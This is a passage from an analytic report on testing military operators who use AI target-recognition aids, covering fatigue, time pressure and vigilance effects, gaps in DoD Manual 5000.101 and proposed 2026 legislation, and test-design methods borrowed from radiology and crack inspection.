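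Time pressure can also change how people search. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices had either five or ten seconds to look for guns and knives in X-ray images, which they uncovered piece by piece with a mouse. Those with five seconds gave up sooner on bags without a weapon. Their sensitivity was lower (1.96 compared with 2.81), and they were less inclined to report a weapon (criterion −0.05 compared with −0.24). They were also worse at finding weapons in unusual places than in the usual one, while people with ten seconds did equally well in both. Part of the difference in criterion may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted every failure to answer in time as "no weapon". A field test should record missing answers separately.

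Rieger and colleagues found no sign that people under time pressure depended more on their aid, which was right 85 percent of the time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on AI support in emergency medicine, cites research in which people accepted more advice when they had more time. These results may differ because the experiments limited the time for different steps. Hua and colleagues limited the time to look but not the time to consider the advice. If the time to consider the advice is also limited, keeping the first answer may be quicker. Testers should therefore find out which step is short of time in real operations and limit the time for that step.

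### Competing tasks

Giving people a second task makes them respond more slowly and miss more signals, according to research cited in *Control Room Operators' Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption*. A busy operator may also rely more on an automated aid. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people asked for automated help more often on difficult tasks and were more easily influenced by it, which hurt their performance when the help was unreliable. That experiment made the main task harder rather than adding a second one, so it is only indirect evidence about workload.

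An operator may miss a target during a busy period because they never looked at it, looked too briefly or wanted more evidence before reporting it. Eye tracking can show whether they looked, and false alarms help to separate the other two causes. If hits and false alarms both decrease for objects the operator did look at, the operator's criterion for reporting a target has probably become stricter.

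The comparison also needs a condition without the added workload. The Army drone operators who checked alerts while looking for a person in a crowd had two jobs throughout, so their results can't show how much the second job affected their performance. Testers should score both jobs, because operators can keep up their performance on one by neglecting the other. If a gunner still finds 80 percent of the targets but answers only 70 percent of radio calls, down from 95, the extra load has had an effect that doesn't appear in the target score.

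Testers can measure operators' workload to check that their "high load" condition really was harder. A busier schedule doesn't guarantee this, since a skilled crew may hardly notice a few more messages. Rieger and colleagues used a standard workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combines physiological signals with behaviour to classify workload during the task.

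### Fear and high stakes

The effect of fear on the criterion should depend on which mistake the operator fears. A gunner who expects to be shot at has reason to call a figure an enemy on little evidence, while one who has just heard about a friendly-fire death has reason to wait. Both are under stress, but their average criterion would be a poor estimate of either one's.

Higher stakes seem to slow people down, even when they are in no danger. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people made diagnoses with AI support. The high-stakes group took 0.44 standard deviations longer than the low-stakes group but trusted the AI about as much. The extra time may not have helped them much. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were better at keeping a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong, but in the high-stakes group this link nearly disappeared.

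None of these people feared for their lives, and no ethical test can make soldiers believe they are in mortal danger. Testers can use simulated return fire, a watching commander, team scores or a hard run before the session, but each reproduces only part of the experience. A run, for example, raises the operator's heart rate but puts nothing at stake.

### Long watches

Even rested operators with time to spare get worse at noticing rare events. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British aircrew were missing German submarines on their radar. He had people watch a clock hand for occasional irregular jumps, and they missed more of them as time went on. The decline was clearest after half an hour of a two-hour task, but *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* notes later research in which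 it appeared within five minutes on demanding tasks.

Accurate aids may make this worse by changing the operator's job from searching for targets to supervising the aid. When the aid is nearly always right, the operator spends hours watching for a rare mistake, much as participants in Mackworth's clock test watched for an occasional jump of the hand.

Researchers still disagree about why observers miss more signals the longer they keep watch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of experiments and three explanations. Observers may become less able to tell signals from other events, want more evidence before reporting a signal, or stop watching for short periods. Reviews in the 1970s mostly found that observers wanted more evidence. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies found that observers usually also became less able to tell signals from other events, but later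 critics replied that much of this measured decline was an artefact of too few false alarms.

Suppose an operator's criterion becomes stricter during a watch, and this alone lowers the hit rate from 90 to 70 percent and the true false-alarm rate from 0.5 to 0.04 percent. With 100 non-targets in each half of the watch, the tester will probably see no false alarms in either half. After the usual half-case correction, d′ appears to drop from 3.9 to 3.1, although it hasn't changed. Looking only at hits doesn't solve the problem, because the detection rate alone hides changes in response bias, as *Beyond detection rate* argues.

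One remedy is to include many convincing non-targets, such as excavators among tanks, so that operators raise enough false alarms to measure. In an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched for words naming four-legged animals. Their sensitivity seemed to fall over time, but this decline disappeared when the researchers compared the targets only with similar words, such as the names of other creatures.

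Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. A test with frequent pauses or a score after every image may therefore hide the decline. Test sessions need to last as long as a real watch, have the same breaks, and include targets and seeded errors in both the first and last half-hour. The sonar sessions lasted well over an hour, but ten objects per session were too few to show whether operators' performance declined towards the end.

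### Producing stress ethically

Each condition needs several levels, including an easy one, and its own safeguards.

| Condition | How to produce it | Possible levels | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of sleep | Supervised wakefulness, or the unit's own watch schedule | About 1, 12, 18 and 24 hours awake | No driving or live weapons until the person has slept |
| Time pressure | Objects that join a queue faster | Half the expected rate, the full rate and one and a half times the rate | Scores that stay out of personnel files |
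| Competing tasks | Radio messages, a second sensor or a vehicle to control | None, a normal load and the busiest load expected | Practice at each task separately |
| Fear or high stakes | Simulated fire, team scores, a watching commander, exertion | Neutral, then one source of pressure at a time | Honesty about the real danger, and a way to stop at once |
| Long watches | An uninterrupted watch with few targets | The planned length, scored in half-hour blocks | The breaks that regulations require |

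The sonar experiment shows what the first row involves. An ethics board approved it, and operators could withdraw without penalty. The researchers tested them for alcohol, gave the women pregnancy tests before the night without sleep, and made sure a rested person took everyone home. Operators needed their officer's approval before they could consent. That is normal in an armed force, but testers should make sure the officer doesn't learn who later refused or dropped out. Otherwise, operators may feel they are under orders to take part.

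Tests can also use longer periods without sleep. *Effects of 36 hours of sleep deprivation on military-related tasks* describes an experiment, also approved by an ethics board, that included handgun shooting. *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* found that a short sleep only partly reversed the effects on decision-making, so crews who sleep in short stretches should be tested separately. The sonar operators also had to go without caffeine, which made the experiment better controlled but the operators less typical of sailors. A test of a unit could allow coffee and record how much people drink.

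### The objection that no test reproduces combat

Critics can fairly say that testing tired volunteers in a soundproof booth does not reproduce the conditions sailors face in a minefield. Such tests could even overstate the effects of fatigue at sea, since Smith and colleagues cite evidence that lack of sleep impairs performance less on motivating tasks.

The usual reply is that a test needn't reproduce combat if it measures performance at several levels of load. In the face-matching experiment, unaided accuracy fell by 0.4 points per second as the time available dropped from ten seconds to five, and by 0.9 points per second as it dropped from five to two. With the algorithm's help, accuracy fell by 0.1 and 0.6 points per second. These figures are a poor basis for predicting accuracy at a border post, but unlike the results of a single stressful session, they show that accuracy falls faster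 as time runs out and that the aid slows the decline without stopping it.

A test shows how operators perform only within the range of conditions it covers. Hua and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged nearly 90 percent of face pairs correctly with either two seconds or unlimited time, but only about 60 percent with a fifth of a second. A tester who stopped at two seconds would have concluded that time pressure was harmless. Tests should therefore go beyond the load planners expect and, if possible, keep increasing it until performance clearly breaks down.

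Testers cannot use the decline in operators' performance under one condition to estimate the decline under another. The effect of long hours awake, for example, is a poor guide to the effect of fear. Two moderate pressures may also do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. Once testers have measured each condition alone, they should test the combination that the unit is most likely to meet, such as a fast queue at the end of a night watch, with and without the AI aid.

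Klein and Feltmate describe a conflict between control and realism throughout vigilance research. They cite Klein and Hilchey, who advised researchers to use several different methods. For a targeting aid, these could be a laboratory session that tests fatigue, time pressure and workload separately, a simulator session that combines them, and a field exercise with fewer measurements but real equipment and weather. If the aid helps tired operators in the first two but not in the third, testers should look for what the exercise added that could explain the difference before they trust either result.

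## What present military rules require

Tests with seeded errors and tired crews cost money and take up scarce operators' time, so testers will often have to show that a rule requires the tests. In the United States, the main rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It requires testers to evaluate the operator and the aid together, but it sets no minimum score for the pair and doesn't specifically require anyone to count how often operators accept wrong labels or reject right ones.

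### What the binding manual demands

The manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and applies throughout the department, including to secret programmes. It binds programme managers, who run a system's development, and the operational test agencies, which test it on realistic missions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, can approve exceptions for systems on the office's oversight list.

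Nothing in the official record suggests that the department replaced or withdrew the manual in the first half of 2026. The department, now called the Department of War, publishes its official list of manuals as *DoW Manuals & Publications*. The list includes changes made as late as July 2026, but none to this manual. The only new test manual it lists from 2026 covers cybersecurity.

An operational test of the AI model by itself "may" include certain checks, but a test of the model inside the full system "must" evaluate how the model interacts with the human-machine team. A programme that offers only the manufacturer's accuracy figure therefore doesn't comply.

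Under "human-machine integration", the manual lists eight things for testers to evaluate:

- the tasks the system has to do, counting the human as part of the system
- usability
- accuracy, unintended actions, response time and workload
- how well the user can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside its normal limits
- the existence of confidence between the user and the system
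- the user's ability to recognise and react to unexpected behaviour
- the instructions and resources that users receive
- the effectiveness and suitability of human-machine teaming

The manual's glossary defines the accuracy of an AI-enabled system as the percentage of correct predictions made by the model. But if the human is part of the system, accuracy should mean the share of objects that the operator and the aid get right together. In the earlier drone example, the aid alone is 95 percent accurate, while the pair is about 99 percent accurate if the operator checks every flag and 97 percent accurate if the operator checks half of them. A report that gives a single accuracy figure has to state whether it is for the aid alone or for the operator and aid together.

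Test plans must also include measures of the model such as recall, which is the hit rate, and precision, which is the share of the aid's "target" calls that are right. The drone aid's precision would rise from 28 percent to 95 percent if half the objects in the test set were targets. The manual partly guards against this by calling for test data that represent operations, but testers should still check what share of the test objects were targets before relying on any precision figure.

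The manual uses "workload" to mean how much work the system can handle, not the strain on the operator. Two crews that each process 200 objects an hour would score the same, even if one worked comfortably and the other was at its limit. Elsewhere the manual calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators" to inform the system's development. Testers who want to measure fatigue or mental load can cite that line, but the manual doesn't require them to test tired or overloaded operators.

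The manual's entry on confidence could reward over-reliance, because an operator who believes every label has high confidence in the aid. Testers need to know whether operators are more confident in the aid when it is right than when it is wrong, but the manual doesn't require testers to measure this.

The entry on the list closest to automation bias is the user's ability to recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. How much this covers depends on what counts as unexpected. The drone aid wrongly flags 49 of 980 non-targets while working as specified, so a programme could argue that wrong labels are expected and that only crashes or bizarre outputs count. A tester could reply that each wrong label is unexpected for the operator who sees it. On that reading, seeded errors are an obvious way to meet the requirement. No entry mentions operators who reject correct advice, although a test of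 the combined accuracy of operator and aid would detect some of the resulting errors.

### A strategy with no required contents

Every test plan under the manual must "include the human-machine teaming evaluation strategy", but the manual doesn't specify what the strategy should contain. A programme could satisfy that wording with a demonstration and a questionnaire about trust, without testing how operators perform unaided, with errors planted in the AI's output, or after a night without sleep. Whether such a plan is approved depends on who reviews it.

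Testers must also define what counts as enough testing. The manual gives two example measures, which are how much the test images differ from the training images and how closely they match the real environment. Neither measure covers the operators, so a test with 10,000 varied images and four operators might look thorough. Because these are only examples, testers are free to add a minimum number of operators or a limit on how far the weakest operator may fall below the average. Without such a requirement, an average hit rate of 85 percent could come from twenty operators who perform similarly, or from ten who find 98 percent of the targets and ten who find 72 percent.

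The team that plans the tests must include experts in AI and its data. The manual doesn't add a requirement for an expert in human performance, although it refers to a companion instruction for the team's other duties. This omission seems a mistake, because a specialist in machine learning may not know that people search differently when half the test cases contain a target.

Testers can still find indirect support in two other requirements. The manual requires a set of test data that developers never see, and that set must allow for "spurious or erroneous inputs". These inputs mainly test how the aid handles bad data, but if they make it mislabel a vehicle, testers can show operators the result and see how they respond. Test plans must also explain how simulation will help to test "infrequent and dangerous conditions", which suits tests of rare targets and rare errors.

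### Who sets the pass mark

None of the manual's five sections gives a figure that an operator and an aid have to reach together. The manual refers instead to the performance levels that each programme defines in its requirements, and to a companion manual for general measures. A system may therefore have a strict standard for the pair in its own documents. If it doesn't, testers can report that a crew accepted 27 non-targets among 980, but they will have no standard for deciding whether the system failed.

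The department replaced its joint process for writing requirements in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. Testers who join a programme now should ask early whether it sets a numerical performance requirement for the operator and aid together, because a programme that has already chosen an aid has little reason to add one that the aid might fail. The solicitation for an aided gun mount discussed earlier had no such requirement.

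Base rates and the harm done by each kind of mistake differ greatly between missions, which is a good reason for a manual not to set one number for all systems. It is also a reason for each programme to choose its own number, and the manual could require that.

### Systems outside the manual

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Most software that draws a box around a target, such as a tank, is trained this way, so ordinary target recognition aids fall within the manual's scope. It does not apply to generative AI, reinforcement learning or "other advanced types of AI".

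The exclusion matters more as recognition aids begin to generate text. Suppose a classifier labels a vehicle "tank" and a language model adds a paragraph explaining why it is probably hostile. The operator sees both on one screen, but the manual covers only the classifier. The experiments on explanations showed that such a paragraph can make people more willing to follow the advice. A test of the label alone would therefore not measure how operators perform with the display they will use in the field. Other test policy presumably still applies to the paragraph, but it includes no procedures written for such text.

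The Pentagon is giving more priority to the excluded systems. In January 2026 the Secretary of War issued an AI memorandum that set up seven priority projects and emphasized speed. One project, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management. Current agents mostly run on language models, so the manual's procedures probably won't apply to them until the department writes the update promised in the manual for such systems.

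### Guidebooks and other advice

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during a system's development. It is guidance, so a programme can ignore it without breaking a rule. The Defense Acquisition University's log gives its date as 27 February 2025 and lists no replacement as of April 2026.

The guidebook covers reliance better than the manual does. It lists "calibrated trust" and human-machine teaming among the areas where testing is critical, because problems found late are expensive to fix. It also recommends actions for human-systems integration, the practice of designing and testing a system together with the people and procedures it depends on. Its first release leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning for a later one, so the advice has much the same gap as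 the manual.

According to the guidebook, it is hard to generalise from any one test, because small changes in an input can alter a model's output and developers change their models often. Operators add to this difficulty, because an update that moves the aid's threshold can also change how a crew treats its boxes.

A separate framework from April 2024 divides human-systems integration for AI into 13 concepts that testers can evaluate. It is also expressly non-binding. Its most useful advice is to test with typical users rather than "golden crews", meaning hand-picked operators who make a system look good. An entrance test like the one in the Army's sensor experiments would go against this advice.

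Some older standards address the equipment around the operator. MIL-STD-1472 gives design criteria for equipment such as displays and controls, and MIL-STD-46855 describes the human-engineering work that a contractor should do. ANSI/HFES 400, a civilian standard, provides a nine-level scale for rating how ready a technology is for human use. These standards can prevent unreadable screens and controls that operators can't reach while wearing gloves. But a legible display can still show the wrong label for a target, so testers can't treat compliance with a design standard as evidence that operators will notice the error.

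The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy names automation bias and calls on states to train personnel well enough to reduce the risk of it. The declaration isn't legally binding, and a state could provide this training without checking whether its operators accepted fewer wrong labels afterwards.

### The autonomy directive and the bills that would change it

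DoD Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, is the US Department of Defense's rule on autonomy in weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A tester can't easily show that a crew has failed such a requirement, because even an analyst who approves a target after one second has made a judgment of some kind, as has one who checks three images first.

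The House Armed Services Committee wants to extend the directive to software that only advises. Its version of the yearly defence policy bill, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would have the Pentagon write rules for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including target development and engagement recommendations. The rules would plainly cover an aid like Maven, whether or not it is called a weapon. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called the proposal a "big change".

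The House text would require testing and training that match the risk of the mission, but it would leave almost everything else to the department, which would have a year to write the policy. The committee's summary describes requirements for "rapid revalidation" of such systems, which is stricter than the bill's requirement for procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities" after changes to software, models or data. A tester would want revalidation, because a procedure for fielding quickly need not include a check that operators still use the aid well.

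Two Senate bills from June 2026 go into more detail. One, Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682), introduced on 4 June, would require regular tests of how well operators identify targets manually. The stated purpose is to keep operators able to fight when the software fails, but the results would also give testers a recurring baseline for performance without AI, which no other provision here would do. The bill would also let operators report a poor interface without fear of reprisal.

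The incident database in Kelly's bill would also include near misses, in which an AI system selected a target against the commander's intent but nobody fired. If an operator overruled a label that would have led to a strike on a bus, the case would be recorded, and testers could use it to decide which errors to seed in tests. The bill is weaker on aids to human operators, because its certification rule applies only to weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision. Its public benchmarks for "human-machine team performance" would cover AI components in autonomous weapons, which the bill defines as weapons that need no further human intervention once activated.

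Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act; U.S. Senate, 2026), comes closer to the operator's problem. It covers weapon systems that cue or recommend targets to a person. Tests of these systems "may include" whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject recommendations, so a programme could skip that test. Changing "may" to "shall" would make this the strongest of the proposals on automation bias. The bill does require tests with a realistic civilian presence. It would also require systems to give operators feedback on the quality of the data behind their output, which could help with a failure like the one reported at Minab, where the data were out of date.

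The HALO Act exempts semi-autonomous systems from its senior-level review, apparently because a person still selects the target. The exemption would cover most aids, though they would still have to go through testing. Patriot's record is a good argument against relying on that reasoning, because a person confirmed at least one of the mistaken shots.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put a broader framework into its draft of the defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require systems to let operators supervise and intervene, and to keep records of their target selection. It would also ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), which would turn the directive's phrase into law. The records would be more useful to a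 tester than the phrase, because the records could show what an operator saw and did before each approval.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that drew on its own version and the one the House had passed in July. Negotiators can drop or rewrite anything in either version, so testers should rely on the final act rather than the provisions described here. The Institute for Law & AI lists a framework for assessing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons among the notable provisions of the previous year's act. Such a framework will help testers only if it also covers the people who use the models.

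### Where the requirements stop

The table compares the manual with the three proposals whose wording bears most directly on operators.

| | Manual 5000.101 (in force) | Kelly's bill | HALO Act | House text, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between operators | No requirement to report them | Regular checks of manual target identification | No specific test | Left to the new policy |
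| Automation bias | Not named; covers reactions to unexpected behaviour | Not named; would log human-machine interaction failures | Tests may check whether operators can reject advice | Left to the new policy |
| Stress and fatigue | Calls for cognitive and physiological assessments, with no set conditions | Training with jamming and lost communications; nothing on fatigue | Tests may check whether operators have enough time | Left to the new policy |
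| Numerical pass mark | None; each programme defines its own levels | None; DOT&E would publish benchmarks within 18 months | None; calls for benchmarks of team performance | None |
| Retesting | Programme manager must set the triggers | After significant updates, for weapons that act without supervision | After changes, as DOT&E directs | Periodic review; procedures for fast fielding after changes |

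The manual allows every measurement described in the earlier sections, and several would be natural ways to meet its requirements, but a programme could also leave most of them out. The table shows that the manual, which was written for AI systems, leaves others to decide whether to measure over-reliance. The table doesn't cover the manual's companion documents or the requirements of individual systems, so some American programmes may still have to measure it.

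### Who would check the tests

A one-line requirement for a teaming strategy can work if a strong reviewer sends back weak strategies. That job falls largely to DOT&E, at least for the systems it oversees, and the office has been shrinking. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. DOT&E still reports test results each year, but the official who signed its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) was only performing the duties of director.

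The cuts probably mean less outside scrutiny, but not necessarily fewer tests, because the armed services' own test agencies carry those out. If a programme proposes to measure trust with a questionnaire, someone has to know why that is inadequate and have the time to object.

Congress, meanwhile, has been proposing more work for the office. Kelly's bill would have it certify the most autonomous weapons and publish the benchmarks. The HALO Act would have it approve test plans, oversee the writing of new standards and run a database of incidents. The Senate committee's draft would make it responsible for ensuring that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. An office with a third of its former budget could hardly do all of this well. A rushed benchmark could be worse than none, because programmes would design their systems to meet it.

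The negotiated defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), does address testing, with sections on deputy directors for DOT&E, regional test centres and an alternative route through testing for designated programmes. More test centres would help with access to ranges and simulators, but finding operators may be the harder problem, as it was for the Army's aeromedical laboratory.

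### Should the standards bind?

The first argument for binding standards is that a programme office has little incentive to look for operator error. Discovering that its operators accept one wrong label in four may delay the system, and guidance leaves the office free not to check. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". Clark adds that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another's work. An aid that replaces some of them also removes their checks, so it seems reasonable to require evidence that something else catches the errors.

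Advocacy groups argue more broadly for limits on military AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* cites the group's own poll, in which 75 percent of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress in October to include robust limits in the defence bill. Public support is a reason to legislate, but testers can't use it to work out what counts as meaningful judgement by an operator at a screen. Americans for Responsible Innovation also faulted the House draft for failing to strengthen human oversight of autonomous weapons. That criticism is partly fair, because the draft leaves so much to the department. But for aids that only recommend targets, the House wording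 goes further than the bills with the most language on human responsibility.

Opponents worry first about delay. The House bill sets a goal of having new AI models running on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. A long test of operators would not fit into that schedule, but a basic one might. The earlier calculation for seeded errors gave two groups of 35 operators, with 175 objects per operator. At a minute per object, each operator would need just under three hours. Preparing the images and the simulator takes much longer the first time, though testers could reuse some of that work. Tests of sleep loss and long watches would also take longer and would be hard to justify for every minor update.

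Rules also go out of date. The manual excluded generative AI from the day it took effect, and the guidebook will need updating as the technology advances, according to its foreword. Bender, who favours oversight, expects the difficulty to be loosening restrictions soon enough as AI improves. This is a strong objection to rules that name a technology or fix an error rate for it, but a weaker one to a rule that testers must measure hits, false alarms and responses to wrong advice. Those measures worked for radar images in 1997 and for face matching in 2024, and language models do not make them obsolete.

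A strict standard for a new aid can leave more people in danger if operators working without the aid face no standard. In the drone example, an operator without the aid mistakes 98 non-targets for targets. With the aid, even a crew that checks only half the flags accepts 27. If a rule allowed no more than 20, the aid would fail, the unit would go on working without it, and the number of false reports would stay at 98. Delaying an aid that would reduce errors has the same effect.

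A rule could deal with this by requiring programmes to test the same operators with and without the aid on the same kind of material. Passing that test would be only a minimum, so the rule would also need to make them report how operator and aid together compare with the aid alone, and how often operators accept wrong advice.

The evidence in the earlier sections makes a much stronger case for requiring these measurements than for a universal pass mark, which would be too lax for some systems and too strict for others. If each programme sets its own pass mark, it can choose one it knows it will meet. Fixing the mark before the test and having someone outside the programme approve it would make that harder. For the most important systems, the approver would normally be DOT&E.

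## Designing a test that accounts for the operator

American rules let each programme decide most of what an operator test includes, so testers have to design their own tests. They can borrow much from radiology, aircraft maintenance and flight testing, where people have spent decades measuring how well a person and a piece of equipment work together.

### Three models from other fields

Radiology offers the closest match. Software marks possible tumours on a scan and a doctor decides what they are, much as an operator judges what is inside a box. US regulations require makers of some of this software to show that it improves doctors' performance. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), non-binding guidance from the US drug and device regulator, recommends a multi-reader multi-case study, in which several doctors (the readers) judge a set of scans (the cases) with and without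 the software. The analysis treats both the doctors and the scans as samples, because the regulator wants results that apply to other doctors and future patients.

Aircraft inspectors look for cracks in engine disks and airframes. The Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a guidance handbook better known as MIL-HDBK-1823A, describes how to test them. Inspectors examine parts with cracks of known size, and analysts fit a curve for the probability of detection (POD), often of the form

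ln[POD / (1 − POD)] = b₀ + b₁ ln(a)

where a is the size of the crack, and b₀ and b₁ come from the data. The usual summary is the size that inspectors detect 90 percent of the time, with a margin that gives 95 percent confidence. The handbook stresses that the aim is to find the largest crack an inspector can miss, not the smallest one an inspector can find. In target recognition, range can take the place of crack size. The result to look for is then the shortest range at which crews start to fail too often, rather than the longest range at which somebody once identified a tank.

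Test pilots rate how hard an aircraft is to fly on a scale that George Cooper and Robert Harper published in 1969. The pilot flies a set task and then answers up to three questions. Was the aircraft controllable? Could the pilot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload? Was it satisfactory as it stood? The answers lead to a rating from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). The test team defines "adequate" before the flight, for instance as staying within 100 feet of a given altitude.

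Testers of targeting aids can also define adequate performance in advance. Pilots' ratings reflect effort, which accuracy scores don't measure, so a pilot who meets the standard only by straining will give a poor rating. But a pilot can see on the altimeter that the aircraft has drifted, whereas an operator who has mistaken an excavator for a tank usually doesn't know it. Ratings can therefore supplement a score for correct answers but can't replace it. Averaging ratings is also risky, since a 2 and an 8 average to a 5, which describes neither pilot's experience.

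### Step 1: Define the decision and the cost of each error

How operators should be tested on a picture of a truck depends on whether answering "target" sends a second drone to look or fires a missile. Testers should write down what happens after each answer, including "not sure" if operators can give that answer in service.

They also need to know how many false alarms the command would accept to avoid one miss. In the earlier comparison, Crew B missed 8 fewer targets than Crew A and raised 180 more false alarms. Crew B is therefore better only if a missed target does more than 22.5 times as much harm as a false alarm.

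This judgement belongs to the command and its lawyers, not to the testers. Some will refuse to put a ratio on civilian lives, but they can instead set one limit for misses and another for false alarms. Separate limits are easier to agree on, although any pair still implies a trade-off between the two errors.

### Step 2: Sample typical operators

US law defines an operational test partly by its purpose of determining whether equipment is effective and suitable when used by "typical military users". *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report on a 2021 workshop from the University of Maryland laboratory ARLIS, cites this definition and argues for evaluating the human and the machine as one system. The inspection handbook says that a test using only the inspector known to be best is unacceptable, and recommends drawing inspectors at random from everyone eligible for the job.

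*Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) recommends testing at least ten inspectors. It also cites an Air Force rule of ten inspectors or 10 percent of the inspector population, whichever is larger. Under that rule, a force with 300 qualified operators would test 30.

A small random sample may not match the force's mix of experience. If a quarter of a force's operators are newcomers, a random sample of 12 has about a one-in-six chance of including at most one. Drawing three newcomers and nine experienced operators, each at random from their own group, avoids this. Testers should also draw from several units, because people who learned from the same instructor may share the same blind spots. The FDA raises a similar concern about readers who all come from one clinic.

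Testers often have to use whichever operators are available. They should then record who was invited, who came and how the two groups differ in experience, so that readers can judge whether the sample makes the system look better than it is.

### Step 3: Build the image set

For testing, a hundred frames from one video of one tank are hardly better than one image. Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, make the same point about several scans of one patient, which are different but not independent. They also prefer test data that come from different sites and times than the training data. For a targeting aid, that means testing on vehicles, places and days that the developers have not used.

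To score the test, testers need to know what each image shows. They can be certain of this with images of vehicles parked on a range, but those vehicles look tidier than vehicles in a war. Recordings from operations are more realistic, but experts may have to decide what they show, and those experts shouldn't also be among the operators in the test. Including both kinds of image lets testers check whether the results agree.

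For tests with yes-or-no answers, the inspection handbook recommends at least 60 cracked sites and at least three times as many sound ones. It adds that 120 cracked sites would give noticeably better precision. ENIQ, a European body for nuclear inspection, also supports the minimum of 60. The handbook calls for at least 100 opportunities for a false alarm if the rate must be below 1 percent, and 1,000 if it must be below 0.1 percent. Patriot's false-alarm rate in 2003 was about 0.005 percent. By the same reasoning, demonstrating that rate would take 20,000 friendly flights, more than any test with human operators can include.

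A set with three non-targets for every target suits the short session that measures sensitivity, but not the long session that measures the operators' criterion.

Parker and colleagues cite simulations that favour testing with cracks of sizes that inspectors find between 3 and 97 percent of the time. Images that everyone gets right, or everyone gets wrong, add little to this kind of curve. But a set built this way contains a larger share of difficult images than operators see in service. To get a realistic overall score, testers have to weight the results at each level of difficulty by how often that level occurs in the field.

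The FDA also permits extra difficult cases, but advises against choosing cases by how well the software does on them. It recommends a "firewall" that lets developers see summary results but not the test images, because an aid can become tuned to a test set its developers know.

### Step 4: Cross operators with images, without and with the aid

Whether an answer is right depends partly on who is looking and partly on how hard the image is. The rest is chance and the way a particular person reacts to a particular image. If n operators each judge the same m images, the standard error (SE) of their average score follows from

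SE² = s²(operators)/n + s²(images)/m + s²(rest)/(nm)

where each s² is the variance from one source. Suppose 12 operators judge 100 images of real targets and get 85 percent right. Suppose also that the three variances are 0.0064, 0.0324 and 0.0887. Then

SE² = 0.000533 + 0.000324 + 0.000074 = 0.000931

and the standard error is about 0.031. An analyst who treats the 1,200 answers as 1,200 independent events would get only 0.010. The correct 95 percent interval for the average runs from about 79 to 91 percent, and the mistaken one from 83 to 87.

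| Operators | Images | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 | 0.031 |
| 12 | 200 | 0.027 |
| 24 | 100 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 400 | 0.034 |

In this example, doubling the number of operators helps more than doubling the number of images. Six operators who each judge 400 images produce twice as many answers as 12 operators who each judge 100, but a less precise average. Adding images could help more if images differed more or operators differed less, so testers should estimate both variances in a small pilot. The operator variance here corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.08, which is not unrealistically high, since Silk's model of trained Army observers implies roughly 0.12 for targets that people detect 80 percent of the time.

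Measuring the effect of the aid means comparing average performance with and without it, and using the same people and images for both averages removes much of the noise. The table below uses the same variances, with 12 operators and 100 images per condition. It assumes a correlation of 0.75 between operators' skill with and without the aid, and the same correlation for image difficulty. The last column gives the gain a test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting.

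| Design | Standard error of the gain | Detectable gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same operators judge every image twice, once with the aid | 0.024 | 7 points |
| Same operators judge every image once, half of them with the aid | 0.027 | 8 points |
| Different operators, same images | 0.037 | 10 points |
| Different operators, different images | 0.043 | 12 points |

In a cross-over study, operators judge every image twice in separate sessions. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between the sessions so that readers forget the images. Operators have the aid for half of the images in the first session and for the other half in the second, which cancels the effect of practice.

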